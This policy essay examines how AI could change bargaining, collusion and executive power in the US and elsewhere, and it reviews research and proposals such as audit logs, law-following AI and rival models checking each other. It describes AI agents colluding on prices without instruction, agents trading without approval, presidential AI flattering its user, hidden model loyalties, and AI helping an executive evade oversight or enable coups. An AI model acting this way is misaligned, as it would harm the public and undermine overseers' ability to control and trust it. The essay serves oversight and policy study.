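Richard Katz and Peter Mair argued more broadly in *Changing Models of Party Organization and Party Democracy* (1995) that the main parties in western Europe were turning into a cartel, which relied on public money, wrote the rules for distributing it, and made losing an election less damaging for all its members. Ruud Koole objected that new parties kept breaking in. Herbert Kitschelt argued that each party has a reason to defect from a cartel whenever defecting would win it votes.

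Germany offers evidence for both sides. In 1967 its main parties tried to keep public campaign money for themselves by passing a law that reimbursed the costs of only those parties with at least 2.5 percent of the vote. The Constitutional Court, which was outside the cartel, struck down that threshold the next year, and parliament lowered it to 0.5 percent. The Greens won 3.2 percent in the European election of 1979 and received millions of marks, which helped them build a national party.

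These deals needed little help from AI. The shared interest was obvious, and mapping software and a consultant were enough. AI should matter more where a mutually beneficial deal is hard to find or hard to trust.

### Experiments with AI mediators

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues tested an AI mediator on small groups of British people who disagreed about public policy. Each person wrote an opinion, the AI drafted statements that the group might endorse, and the members criticised the leading one, which the AI then revised. Participants preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's 56 percent of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The human mediators were not professionals, and nobody had to give anything up by agreeing.

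Later experiments involved actual bargains. In Yang and Nyarko's *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), 344 people negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web address. In half of the conditions, an AI system then interviewed each side confidentially and proposed a revised deal, which replaced the first only if both accepted. Pairs who received a proposal accepted it 87 percent of the time and rated their satisfaction with the final agreement 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale than pairs who received none.

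The timing helps explain this. Before the price is settled, a buyer who needs the address urgently will hide that urgency, because the seller could charge more. Afterwards, the buyer can safely admit it, and the two sides may find that both want a quick sale. The AI's proposals seldom changed the price and mostly added other terms. Older software that tried to improve finished deals did much worse. In one study that Yang and Nyarko cite, only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient agreement improved it.

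The control group never received a second proposal, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the AI's skill from the benefit of reconsidering a deal. The participants also knew that they were not competing with each other for their bonuses, whereas a president and an opposition chair are usually rivals. A secret that one of them admits after this year's budget deal may still be useful to the other at the next election.

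Other comparisons of AI with human mediators have had encouraging but modest results. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) found that AI reduced negative emotion more and suggested more trade-offs than novice human mediators did, but its advantage in joint gains was only marginally significant. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) found that AI prepared people for mediation about as well as human mediators did and guessed their preferences with 36 percent less error.

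### Experiments with AI negotiators

AI systems can also negotiate with each other. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then held about 120,000 negotiations over furniture, a rental and a job. Negotiators with friendlier instructions reached deals more often but got less from them, while more dominant negotiators got more from the deals they reached. An official who mainly wants to avoid deadlock would therefore choose friendlier instructions than one who wants the best terms.

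In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold personal belongings for 69 of the company's employees without asking for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, with a median price of $12. In parallel runs that did not lead to actual exchanges, some people had a weaker model. On average, the stronger model got $2.68 more for the same item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. People rated the two models' deals almost equally fair. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

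If this held in politics, an office with a weaker model might regularly get worse terms from its rivals without noticing. But colleagues trading ping-pong balls have little reason to deceive one another, and Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive.

In the experiment closest to legislators' bargaining, Van Mulders and colleagues used AI agents and no human participants. They trained the agents to represent the Flemish parties that formed a coalition after the 2019 election, and had them negotiate 22 policy topics over four rounds. The largest party came out ahead in all three simulations, and provisions from party manifestos were more likely than invented ones to match the real coalition agreement. Ordinary chatbots were too neutral and agreeable to represent a party faithfully, so the researchers had to train the agents to be partisan. They also cite a test on European Parliament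 records in which models without such training favoured the dominant party's position.

An official who relied on an ordinary chatbot might thus concede too much, or accept a draft biased towards the larger party. But coalition partners expect to share power if they agree, whereas Democrats and Republicans in Congress know that one of them will lose seats at the next election, and their voters may punish them for agreeing at all. None of these experiments included outsiders whom a deal could harm.

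### Collusion without an agreement

Pricing experiments did include outsiders, namely customers. Emilio Calvano and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to collude. With two sellers, they learned to charge prices that captured about 85 percent of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made. When one program cut its price, the other responded with a cut of its own, and both then gradually raised their prices again. With four sellers, their share of that extra profit fell to 56 percent, which fits the idea that more rivals make collusion harder.

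Those programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that chatbot models reached high prices much faster, and that small changes in their instructions affected how high the prices went.

The political equivalent would be two parties whose AI advisers each recommend against investigating the other's leaders, because that would invite retaliation. There would be no deal to expose. Something like this happened without AI in 1999, when both parties let the special prosecutor law expire. But politicians have fewer chances to learn such a pattern than sellers do, because investigations are rare and each one is different, while sellers set prices constantly and can see at once when a competitor cuts them. Sellers can also profit together, while a scandal that loses one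 party an election usually wins it for the other.

### The bribery example again

In the earlier example, a president wanted to silence n = 3 rivals, who would each gain W = 20 by exposing an abuse worth R = 100 to him. Silencing them costs nW/k, where k is the share of each side payment that arrives. If AI raises k from 0.5 to 0.8, the cost falls from 120 to 75, which is less than the abuse is worth to him, so the deal goes through. But if AI also raises each rival's reward for exposure to 35, the cost rises to about 131 and the deal fails again.

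| Reward for exposure (W) | Cost of silence at k = 0.5 | At k = 0.8 | At k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 38 | 30 |
| 20 | 120 | 75 | 60 |
| 25 | 150 | 94 | 75 |
| 35 | 210 | 131 | 105 |

A deal is worthwhile when k/W is greater than n/R, so the direction of AI's effect depends on whether it raises k or W by the larger proportion. Here k rises by 60 percent and W by 75 percent, which makes a deal to stay silent slightly less worthwhile than it was before AI. At k = 0.8, the deal is not worthwhile if W is above about 27.

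AI could raise W by making abuses easier to find and prove. Forethought suggests that overseers use AI to compare an agency's records with its public statements, and gives the example of Britain's Post Office, whose faulty accounting system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. In Bac and Kucuksenel's model, cheaper investigation would also reduce the danger of deals not to investigate.

Governments can also raise the reward deliberately. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) lists tools authorities use against market collusion, including fines, audits, payments to whistleblowers and leniency for cartel members who confess. American law already gives people who expose fraud against the government up to 30 percent of the money recovered. Rewarding someone for exposing a political bargain would be harder, because most political bargains are legal.

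AI could also lower W. If it produces a flood of accusations, voters may pay less attention to each, and a president can dismiss genuine evidence as fabricated. The experiments on mediation and negotiation mainly concern k, so they don't show the direction of the overall effect.

Under unified government, many committee chairs would stay silent without getting anything in return, so easier bargaining may make little difference. AI-assisted deals are a greater risk under divided government, when a president has rivals whose silence is worth bargaining for.

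### Telling a good compromise from collusion

Making agreement easier would often be beneficial. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that a six-week government shutdown would permanently cost the economy about $11 billion. AI might have helped the parties find acceptable terms sooner, or shown them early that none existed. It could also improve laws by finding changes that help one side a lot and hurt the other only slightly.

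A deal looks more like collusion when one side rewards the other for not using a check, when neither could defend the terms in public, or when the people it harms have no effective way to object. Secret negotiation is a weaker sign. In 1983, aides to President Reagan and leading members of Congress met privately to rescue Social Security, the public pension system. The resulting law raised the retirement age to 67 for people born in 1960 or later. Many of them were too young to vote, but the terms were public and they had decades of elections in which to seek changes. California's 2001 district map was also public, but it weakened the elections in which voters could have objected to it.

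The design of an AI mediator could make it easier or harder to overlook people outside the deal. The system that drafted proposals for Yang and Nyarko worked only from the original agreement and interviews with the two parties. A legislature could require its mediator to estimate a deal's effects on other people and publish the estimate before the vote. The estimate might be wrong, but opponents would have something specific to challenge.

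The law that ended the 43-day shutdown in November 2025 contained both kinds of bargain. It reopened the government and let senators sue for at least $500,000 if investigators had obtained their phone records without telling them. The provision did not cover House members, who voted 426 to 0 a week later to repeal it.

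## 2025–2026: AI and a stronger executive

A president has reason to bargain with rivals only while they can stop or expose him. If AI let the executive branch act faster than courts could rule and more secretly than Congress could investigate, the president would no longer need their agreement or silence. Checks would then fail without any collusion between the branches.

*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) argues that AI is likely to strengthen the executive at the other branches' expense unless new policies prevent it. The people who carry out a president's orders today have reasons to refuse unlawful ones. The law protects them from dismissal for refusing, a later president could prosecute them for obeying, and they have consciences. An AI system built only to obey would have none of these reasons. Agencies would also build it to keep secrets,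 so it would not tell a reporter or a committee about its work, and officials might give it the jobs they most wanted to hide.

These three legal scholars also worry that AI could let an agency finish an unlawful action before anyone harmed by it reached a judge. The victims could then only sue for damages, which are hard to win from the federal government. If the action took place online, they might not know that the government was responsible.

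Congress would probably adopt AI more slowly than the executive, because its 535 members disagree, while the executive has a single head and far more tasks to automate. The executive's inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI, and agencies had 1,818 of them in operation or on trial by April 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. But O'Keefe and colleagues accept that AI has not yet fundamentally changed how the executive works, so their argument is mostly a forecast.

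Madison's point about distrust in large plots suggests how much the change could matter. In the earlier example, each member of a plot had a one-in-twenty chance of giving it away, so a plot of fifty people stayed secret about 8 percent of the time. If AI did the work of 45 of them, the other five would keep the secret about 77 percent of the time.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) takes this reasoning to its extreme. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and a leader who could replace them with loyal AI would need far fewer people's consent. This would require AI much more capable than the systems of 2025. Ordinary abuses would become easier well before AI reached that level, because replacing an official with AI removes a person who might object.

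### Presidential control of the bureaucracy

In a lecture the previous October, *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) had argued that AI could put into practice the "unitary executive" theory, which holds that the president should control everything the executive branch does. In his view, the main obstacle had always been practical rather than legal, because one person cannot supervise nearly three million employees. Harry Truman predicted that his successor, General Eisenhower, would sit in the Oval Office and say "Do this! Do that!" and nothing would happen.

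An administration could train a model on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then use it to check every memo and draft rule against his views. The model could also predict his views on matters he had never considered, such as wetlands permits or the labelling of organic food. Rozenshtein's real example is much cruder. In early 2025 the Trump administration's cost-cutting team used Llama 2, a Meta model, to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation. Meta could not have refused, because anyone can download Llama and run it.

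In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, the army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) expects a bigger change from information flowing up to the president. A single system in the Oval Office would draw on data from every department and advise the president directly, though DiNapoli warns that it might also flatter him. Together, the two kinds of system would let a president tell the whole bureaucracy what he wanted and see whether it had complied.

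The case for this is democratic, since voters choose the president and rarely know who decides on wetlands permits. It is strongest where the law leaves the agency a real choice. But many laws require an agency to weigh evidence first, and a model that predicts the president's preference would supply an answer before anyone had looked at the evidence. The Supreme Court's *Slaughter* ruling has since given presidents more legal power over agencies, and AI could give them a practical way to use it.

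Rozenshtein also expects AI to help presidents through emergencies, propaganda, secret operations and stricter enforcement. His argument about emergencies now looks weaker. He thought courts would usually defer to a president who declared an emergency, and mentioned Trump's tariffs as an example, but the Supreme Court struck those tariffs down four months later.

The argument about enforcement is better. Suppose a law sets a fine of $1,000 and the government catches one offender in fifty, so offenders pay $20 on average. If AI catches every offender, the average rises to $1,000, although Congress has not changed the law. Legislators set many penalties on the assumption that officials would ignore minor cases. Rozenshtein imagines a system that finds every person who has overstayed a visa and starts proceedings against all of them.

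### Refusal and leaks before AI

All this matters less if human officials were never much of a check. O'Keefe and colleagues list scandals that insiders exposed, including the My Lai massacre, the abuses at Abu Ghraib and the surveillance programs that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. They also include Fast and Furious, which an agent in the Phoenix office reported to a senator's staff. But a list of exposed scandals cannot show how many stayed hidden, and some of these cases show how often people obey.

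At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers killed several hundred Vietnamese civilians. One helicopter crew rescued some villagers, but most of the soldiers on the ground took part or did nothing, and the army kept the massacre from the public for more than a year. The CIA opened Americans' mail for twenty years, and apparently no insider told the public while it was going on.

Refusals have a mixed record too. In 1972 the head of the tax agency, Johnnie Walters, declined to investigate a list of Nixon's political opponents, and the treasury secretary backed him. In 2004 the leaders of the Justice Department and the FBI threatened to resign over part of a secret surveillance program. President Bush changed that part, and the rest continued. But when Richardson refused to dismiss the Watergate prosecutor, Nixon found another official who would. Refusal seems to work best when the official is hard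 to replace or when a resignation would cause a scandal, and AI would make both situations less common.

Leaks have probably mattered more, because they gave other offices information to act on, as the newspaper report on the CIA's domestic spying did in 1974. After Snowden's disclosures, Congress passed a law in 2015 that ended the government's bulk collection of phone records. So a fall in leaks would weaken Congress even under divided government, when it has a strong motive to investigate.

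Officials who can obstruct an unlawful order can also obstruct a lawful one that carries out what voters chose, and some leaks endanger people for little public benefit. The aim should therefore be to keep the resistance that stops abuses, such as the South Korean officers' delays in 2024, but not every source of delay.

### Whether the other offices can keep up

Offices with few staff might gain the most from AI, because so much of their work now goes undone. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a year and a committee has time to examine 200, or 2 percent. If AI lets the agency make 100,000 decisions and the committee examine 2,000, the share stays the same. If only the agency has AI, the share falls to 0.2 percent. But the committee might use AI to screen all 100,000 decisions and give its staff the 200 that looked most suspicious. Its oversight would then be better than before, provided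 the system picked the right 200 and did not miss the same problems the agency misses.

The committee also has to get the files, and faster reading would not have got the House its Fast and Furious documents any sooner. Rozenshtein uses the law professor Ashley Deeks's phrase "double black box" for AI that is hard to understand and that the government also keeps secret.

AI could help a judge get through a long filing in an afternoon, but faster judges would not have made officials turn back the flights to El Salvador. They would not have ended the tariffs sooner either, because the lower courts had paused their own rulings.

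States may be better placed than Congress to use AI to check the executive. Attorneys general say their offices are overstretched, and AI could help them prepare more cases. Each office can also try a new tool without the agreement of the other 49. But states can't sue over a federal abuse they don't know about, and they have no special access to federal secrets.

AI may help overseers more than agencies in ordinary programs, where most of the files are open. It will probably favour the executive in intelligence and military work, where the executive controls the files and could get the best systems first. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, said in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that checks that evolved at human speed may not work at AI speed. She wants several branches of government to have access to the best systems.

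### Whether AI leaves a better record

AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than people, which Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives as a reason for optimism. These systems write out their reasoning and create records automatically, and other AI systems can search those records for suspicious behaviour. Auditors can also run tests that are impossible with a human official. They could give an agency's model the same application twice, changing only the applicant's political party, and see whether the decision changed.

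Such records are useful only if somebody keeps them, and Forethought notes that government contracts often require AI suppliers to retain no data. Some officials already avoid leaving records. In March 2025 senior officials discussed air strikes on Yemen in a private chat, with some messages set to disappear, and the public found out only because one of them had added a journalist by mistake. A model's written reasoning can also leave out what determined its answer.

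The plot example gives a rough idea of how good the records would have to be. When AI did most of the work, the plot stayed secret 77 percent of the time. To bring that back down to 8 percent, the records would need about a 90 percent chance of reaching someone willing to act on them, and few oversight systems come close to that.

Forethought suggests that Congress require agencies to log their use of AI, treat the logs as federal records, and have warnings sent automatically to a congressional committee or a special court. DiNapoli suggests that Congress refuse to fund a president's own AI system unless it preserves its prompts, outputs and logs. The president could still claim executive privilege over these records, and the public generally can't see them until at least five years after the president leaves office.

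Protecting the logs would cost far more than storing them. A complete record of what officials ask AI would be valuable to foreign spies and would contain private information about citizens. Officials might also stop asking frank questions if an opposing committee could read them the next week. These risks would be smaller if a few cleared auditors could see everything and committees could see only the cases the auditors flagged, but the choice of auditors would then be very important.

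### Separate suppliers and in-house expertise

Logs deal with secrecy, but overseers still need tools to read them, and logs don't make an AI system refuse an unlawful order. Other proposals address these two problems.

| Proposal | Failure it addresses | Who would have to adopt it | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent suppliers for each branch | The executive cuts off or monitors its rivals' tools | Each branch, when it buys AI | Duplicate contracts and security reviews |
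| In-house AI capacity for Congress and courts | Overseers cannot keep up with agencies or test their claims | Congress, through its own budget and the courts' | Salaries, computers and several years of work |
| Logs open to oversight bodies | Fewer people are left to leak | Congress, by law; agencies, in practice | Security risks and less candour |
| Law-following AI | Nobody refuses an unlawful order | AI companies and the agencies that buy from them | Testing, delay and mistaken refusals |
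| Protected reporting channels | Remaining staff are afraid to speak | Congress and the agencies' inspectors general | False alarms and accidental disclosures |
| Models with different allegiances | One model's flaw or hidden loyalty goes unnoticed | Rival offices that each control a model | Extra computing and slower decisions |

Independent suppliers are the easiest of these to arrange, because each office can act alone. Congress already buys its own tools, which limited the damage when the executive stopped using Claude. But separate contracts would not help if the executive restricted what a company could sell to anyone. Even models from different companies also share many errors.

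Congress and the courts would gain more from building in-house capacity. Rozenshtein suggests training judges in the technology, having courts appoint AI experts, and reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science for about $20 million a year until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Congress and the courts could also run downloadable models on their own computers, so that no supplier could see their questions or cut them off, though these models tend to be less capable than the best commercial ones.

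Rozenshtein concedes that expertise does not guarantee political will. When one party controls both Congress and the presidency, a committee with excellent tools may still choose not to investigate the president. A new technology office would help most if members of the minority party could also ask it to examine an agency's systems.

### Law-following AI

The most ambitious proposal is to build the refusal into the AI system. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that AI agents in sensitive government jobs should obey their users only within the law. An AI agent here means a system that can do tasks on a computer as well as a human expert. The agent would refuse an illegal order, and would not use illegal means to carry out a legal one. The law would place duties directly on the agent without giving it a person's rights, which Hernandez Delgado identifies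 as the central innovation in *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025).

They illustrate the need for it with an example set in a prison. A prisoner who needs daily medicine to protect his eyesight insults a guard, and the warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine. The prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged, but he can sue the warden and will probably receive compensation. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, he might have nobody to sue, because the system is not a legal person, the state may be immune, and the medical staff were deceived. Congress could let victims sue the government when its AI breaks the law, but compensation would not restore the prisoner's eyesight.

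For this reason, O'Keefe and colleagues prefer that AI agents be tested before an agency deploys them in dangerous roles, and that those that fail be barred. They also suggest that courts could cancel regulations issued by AI that was not built to follow the law. AI companies already carry out part of the proposal by instructing their agents to obey the law. But an instruction is weaker than a tested requirement, and an agency could ask for an agent without the instruction.

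The hardest question is whose interpretation of the law an AI system should follow. If it relied on its own, it might act on an eccentric reading across the whole government. It could instead predict what a court would decide, but many rules that bind the executive never come before a court. It could also follow the president's legal interpretations, which bind the executive branch and usually come from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. In 2002 that office approved interrogation methods that most experts regard as torture, and it withdrew its main opinion two years later. An AI system that accepted the office's opinions as law would have had no grounds to refuse to help with those interrogations.

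A statute could tell the system to ignore the president's interpretation, but this might violate the president's constitutional authority, a question the article leaves open. Giving judges the last word would risk letting one district judge change the behaviour of every government system at once. This would resemble the nationwide injunctions that the Supreme Court restricted in 2025. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of judges picked at random from around the country.

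These difficulties are smaller for flagrant abuses. An agency clearly may not forge a medical note, spend money without an appropriation or block legislators from voting. A short list of such prohibitions would avoid most disputes about interpretation if doubtful cases went to a human official who had to sign the decision. Courts would still handle plausible but mistaken legal claims.

A longer list would bring other problems. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. Designers would also have to decide whether a system should follow a law's exact words or its purpose. Judges have argued about that for generations, and the designers' single choice would apply to millions of decisions.

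The proposal deals well with officials who break the law, but much less well with other kinds of abuse. A law-following AI system would have carried out the 1942 orders to remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast, as the soldiers did. It would also have helped Hungary's ruling party entrench itself by mostly legal means.

### The cost of delay

O'Keefe and colleagues think the most significant objection to their proposal may be that testing would slow the government's use of AI. Slower adoption could delay benefits and weaken defences against foreign rivals. Forethought also takes the objection seriously, arguing that safeguards for a democracy are of little use if it loses to a foreign competitor.

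An AI system that answers questions about pensions needs little testing for whether it would break the law, but one that can freeze bank accounts or direct drones needs a lot. Requiring legal tests only for systems that can use force, start prosecutions or search private data would exempt most civilian uses. The tests would mainly delay the military, the intelligence agencies and the police, which have the strongest claim to urgency but could also do the most harm.

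### Reporting channels and rival models

As AI takes over more of the executive branch's work, the remaining employees become more important as witnesses. Forethought recommends making it easier for staff in national security agencies to speak to Congress. A 1998 law already lets intelligence employees report an "urgent concern" to Congress through an inspector general. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld from Congress one such complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general told Congress that the complaint existed, and the House impeached Trump three months later.

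The channel worked because the inspector general was willing to use it. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in one night. A direct route to members of Congress from both parties, with protection against dismissal, would depend less on any one official. It would cost little money but would increase the risk that someone mishandled a secret.

O'Keefe and colleagues also ask whether an agency's AI could report abuses to Congress. Its reports would replace some of the leaks that automation removes. But some would be false alarms, and an outsider might trick the system into revealing secrets. Congress would have to require the feature, since officials would prefer systems without it.

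Another idea is to have AI models check one another, as Madison wanted office-holders to do. One model would act for an agency, and another would review its actions and alert someone if they looked unlawful. Forethought expects that using systems from several developers could limit the damage if one system had a hidden loyalty. But models, unlike office-holders, have no careers to protect or voters to please, and an agency that controlled both models could change their allegiance. The reviewing model would therefore have to belong to an office with its own reason to object, such as a committee led by the other party. This review would be worth the delay for decisions to arrest people or use force, but rarely for routine permits.

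Some safeguards also shift power without reducing it. Hadshar told Qureshi that government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to abuse theirs. Letting Congress and the courts share in that oversight would lower the risk of abuse by officials.

### What Congress had adopted by late 2026

The closest Congress came to a law was a draft of the annual defence bill, which the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on June 10, 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require military AI and autonomous weapons to comply with the law of armed conflict, allow human operators to stop them, and keep records of how they select targets. It would also create a database of failures and bar AI from deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

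Two Democratic senators had written most of the text, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. One part would turn an existing Pentagon directive into law, so a defense secretary could no longer simply withdraw the directive. But the text's protections against surveillance of Americans are less specific than those in other Democratic bills, and it urges the military to "maximize uses" of the technology. The Pentagon office that would test the systems also faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

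By October 15, the full House had passed its version of the bill, but the Senate's had only got through committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards in the final text.

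Outside the defence bill, a 2025 California law protects some employees of large AI companies who report catastrophic risks, and an executive order, which a president can revoke at any time, requires the government's AI to be truthful and politically neutral. Neither measure gives Congress access to agencies' logs or makes an agency's AI refuse unlawful orders.

Democrats will have a better opportunity in 2027, because they will control both houses and Congress passes a defence bill every year. They will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority to override his veto, and Rozenshtein observes that both parties like presidential power when they hold it. A rule that took effect in January 2029 might be easier to pass, since neither party knows who will be president then.
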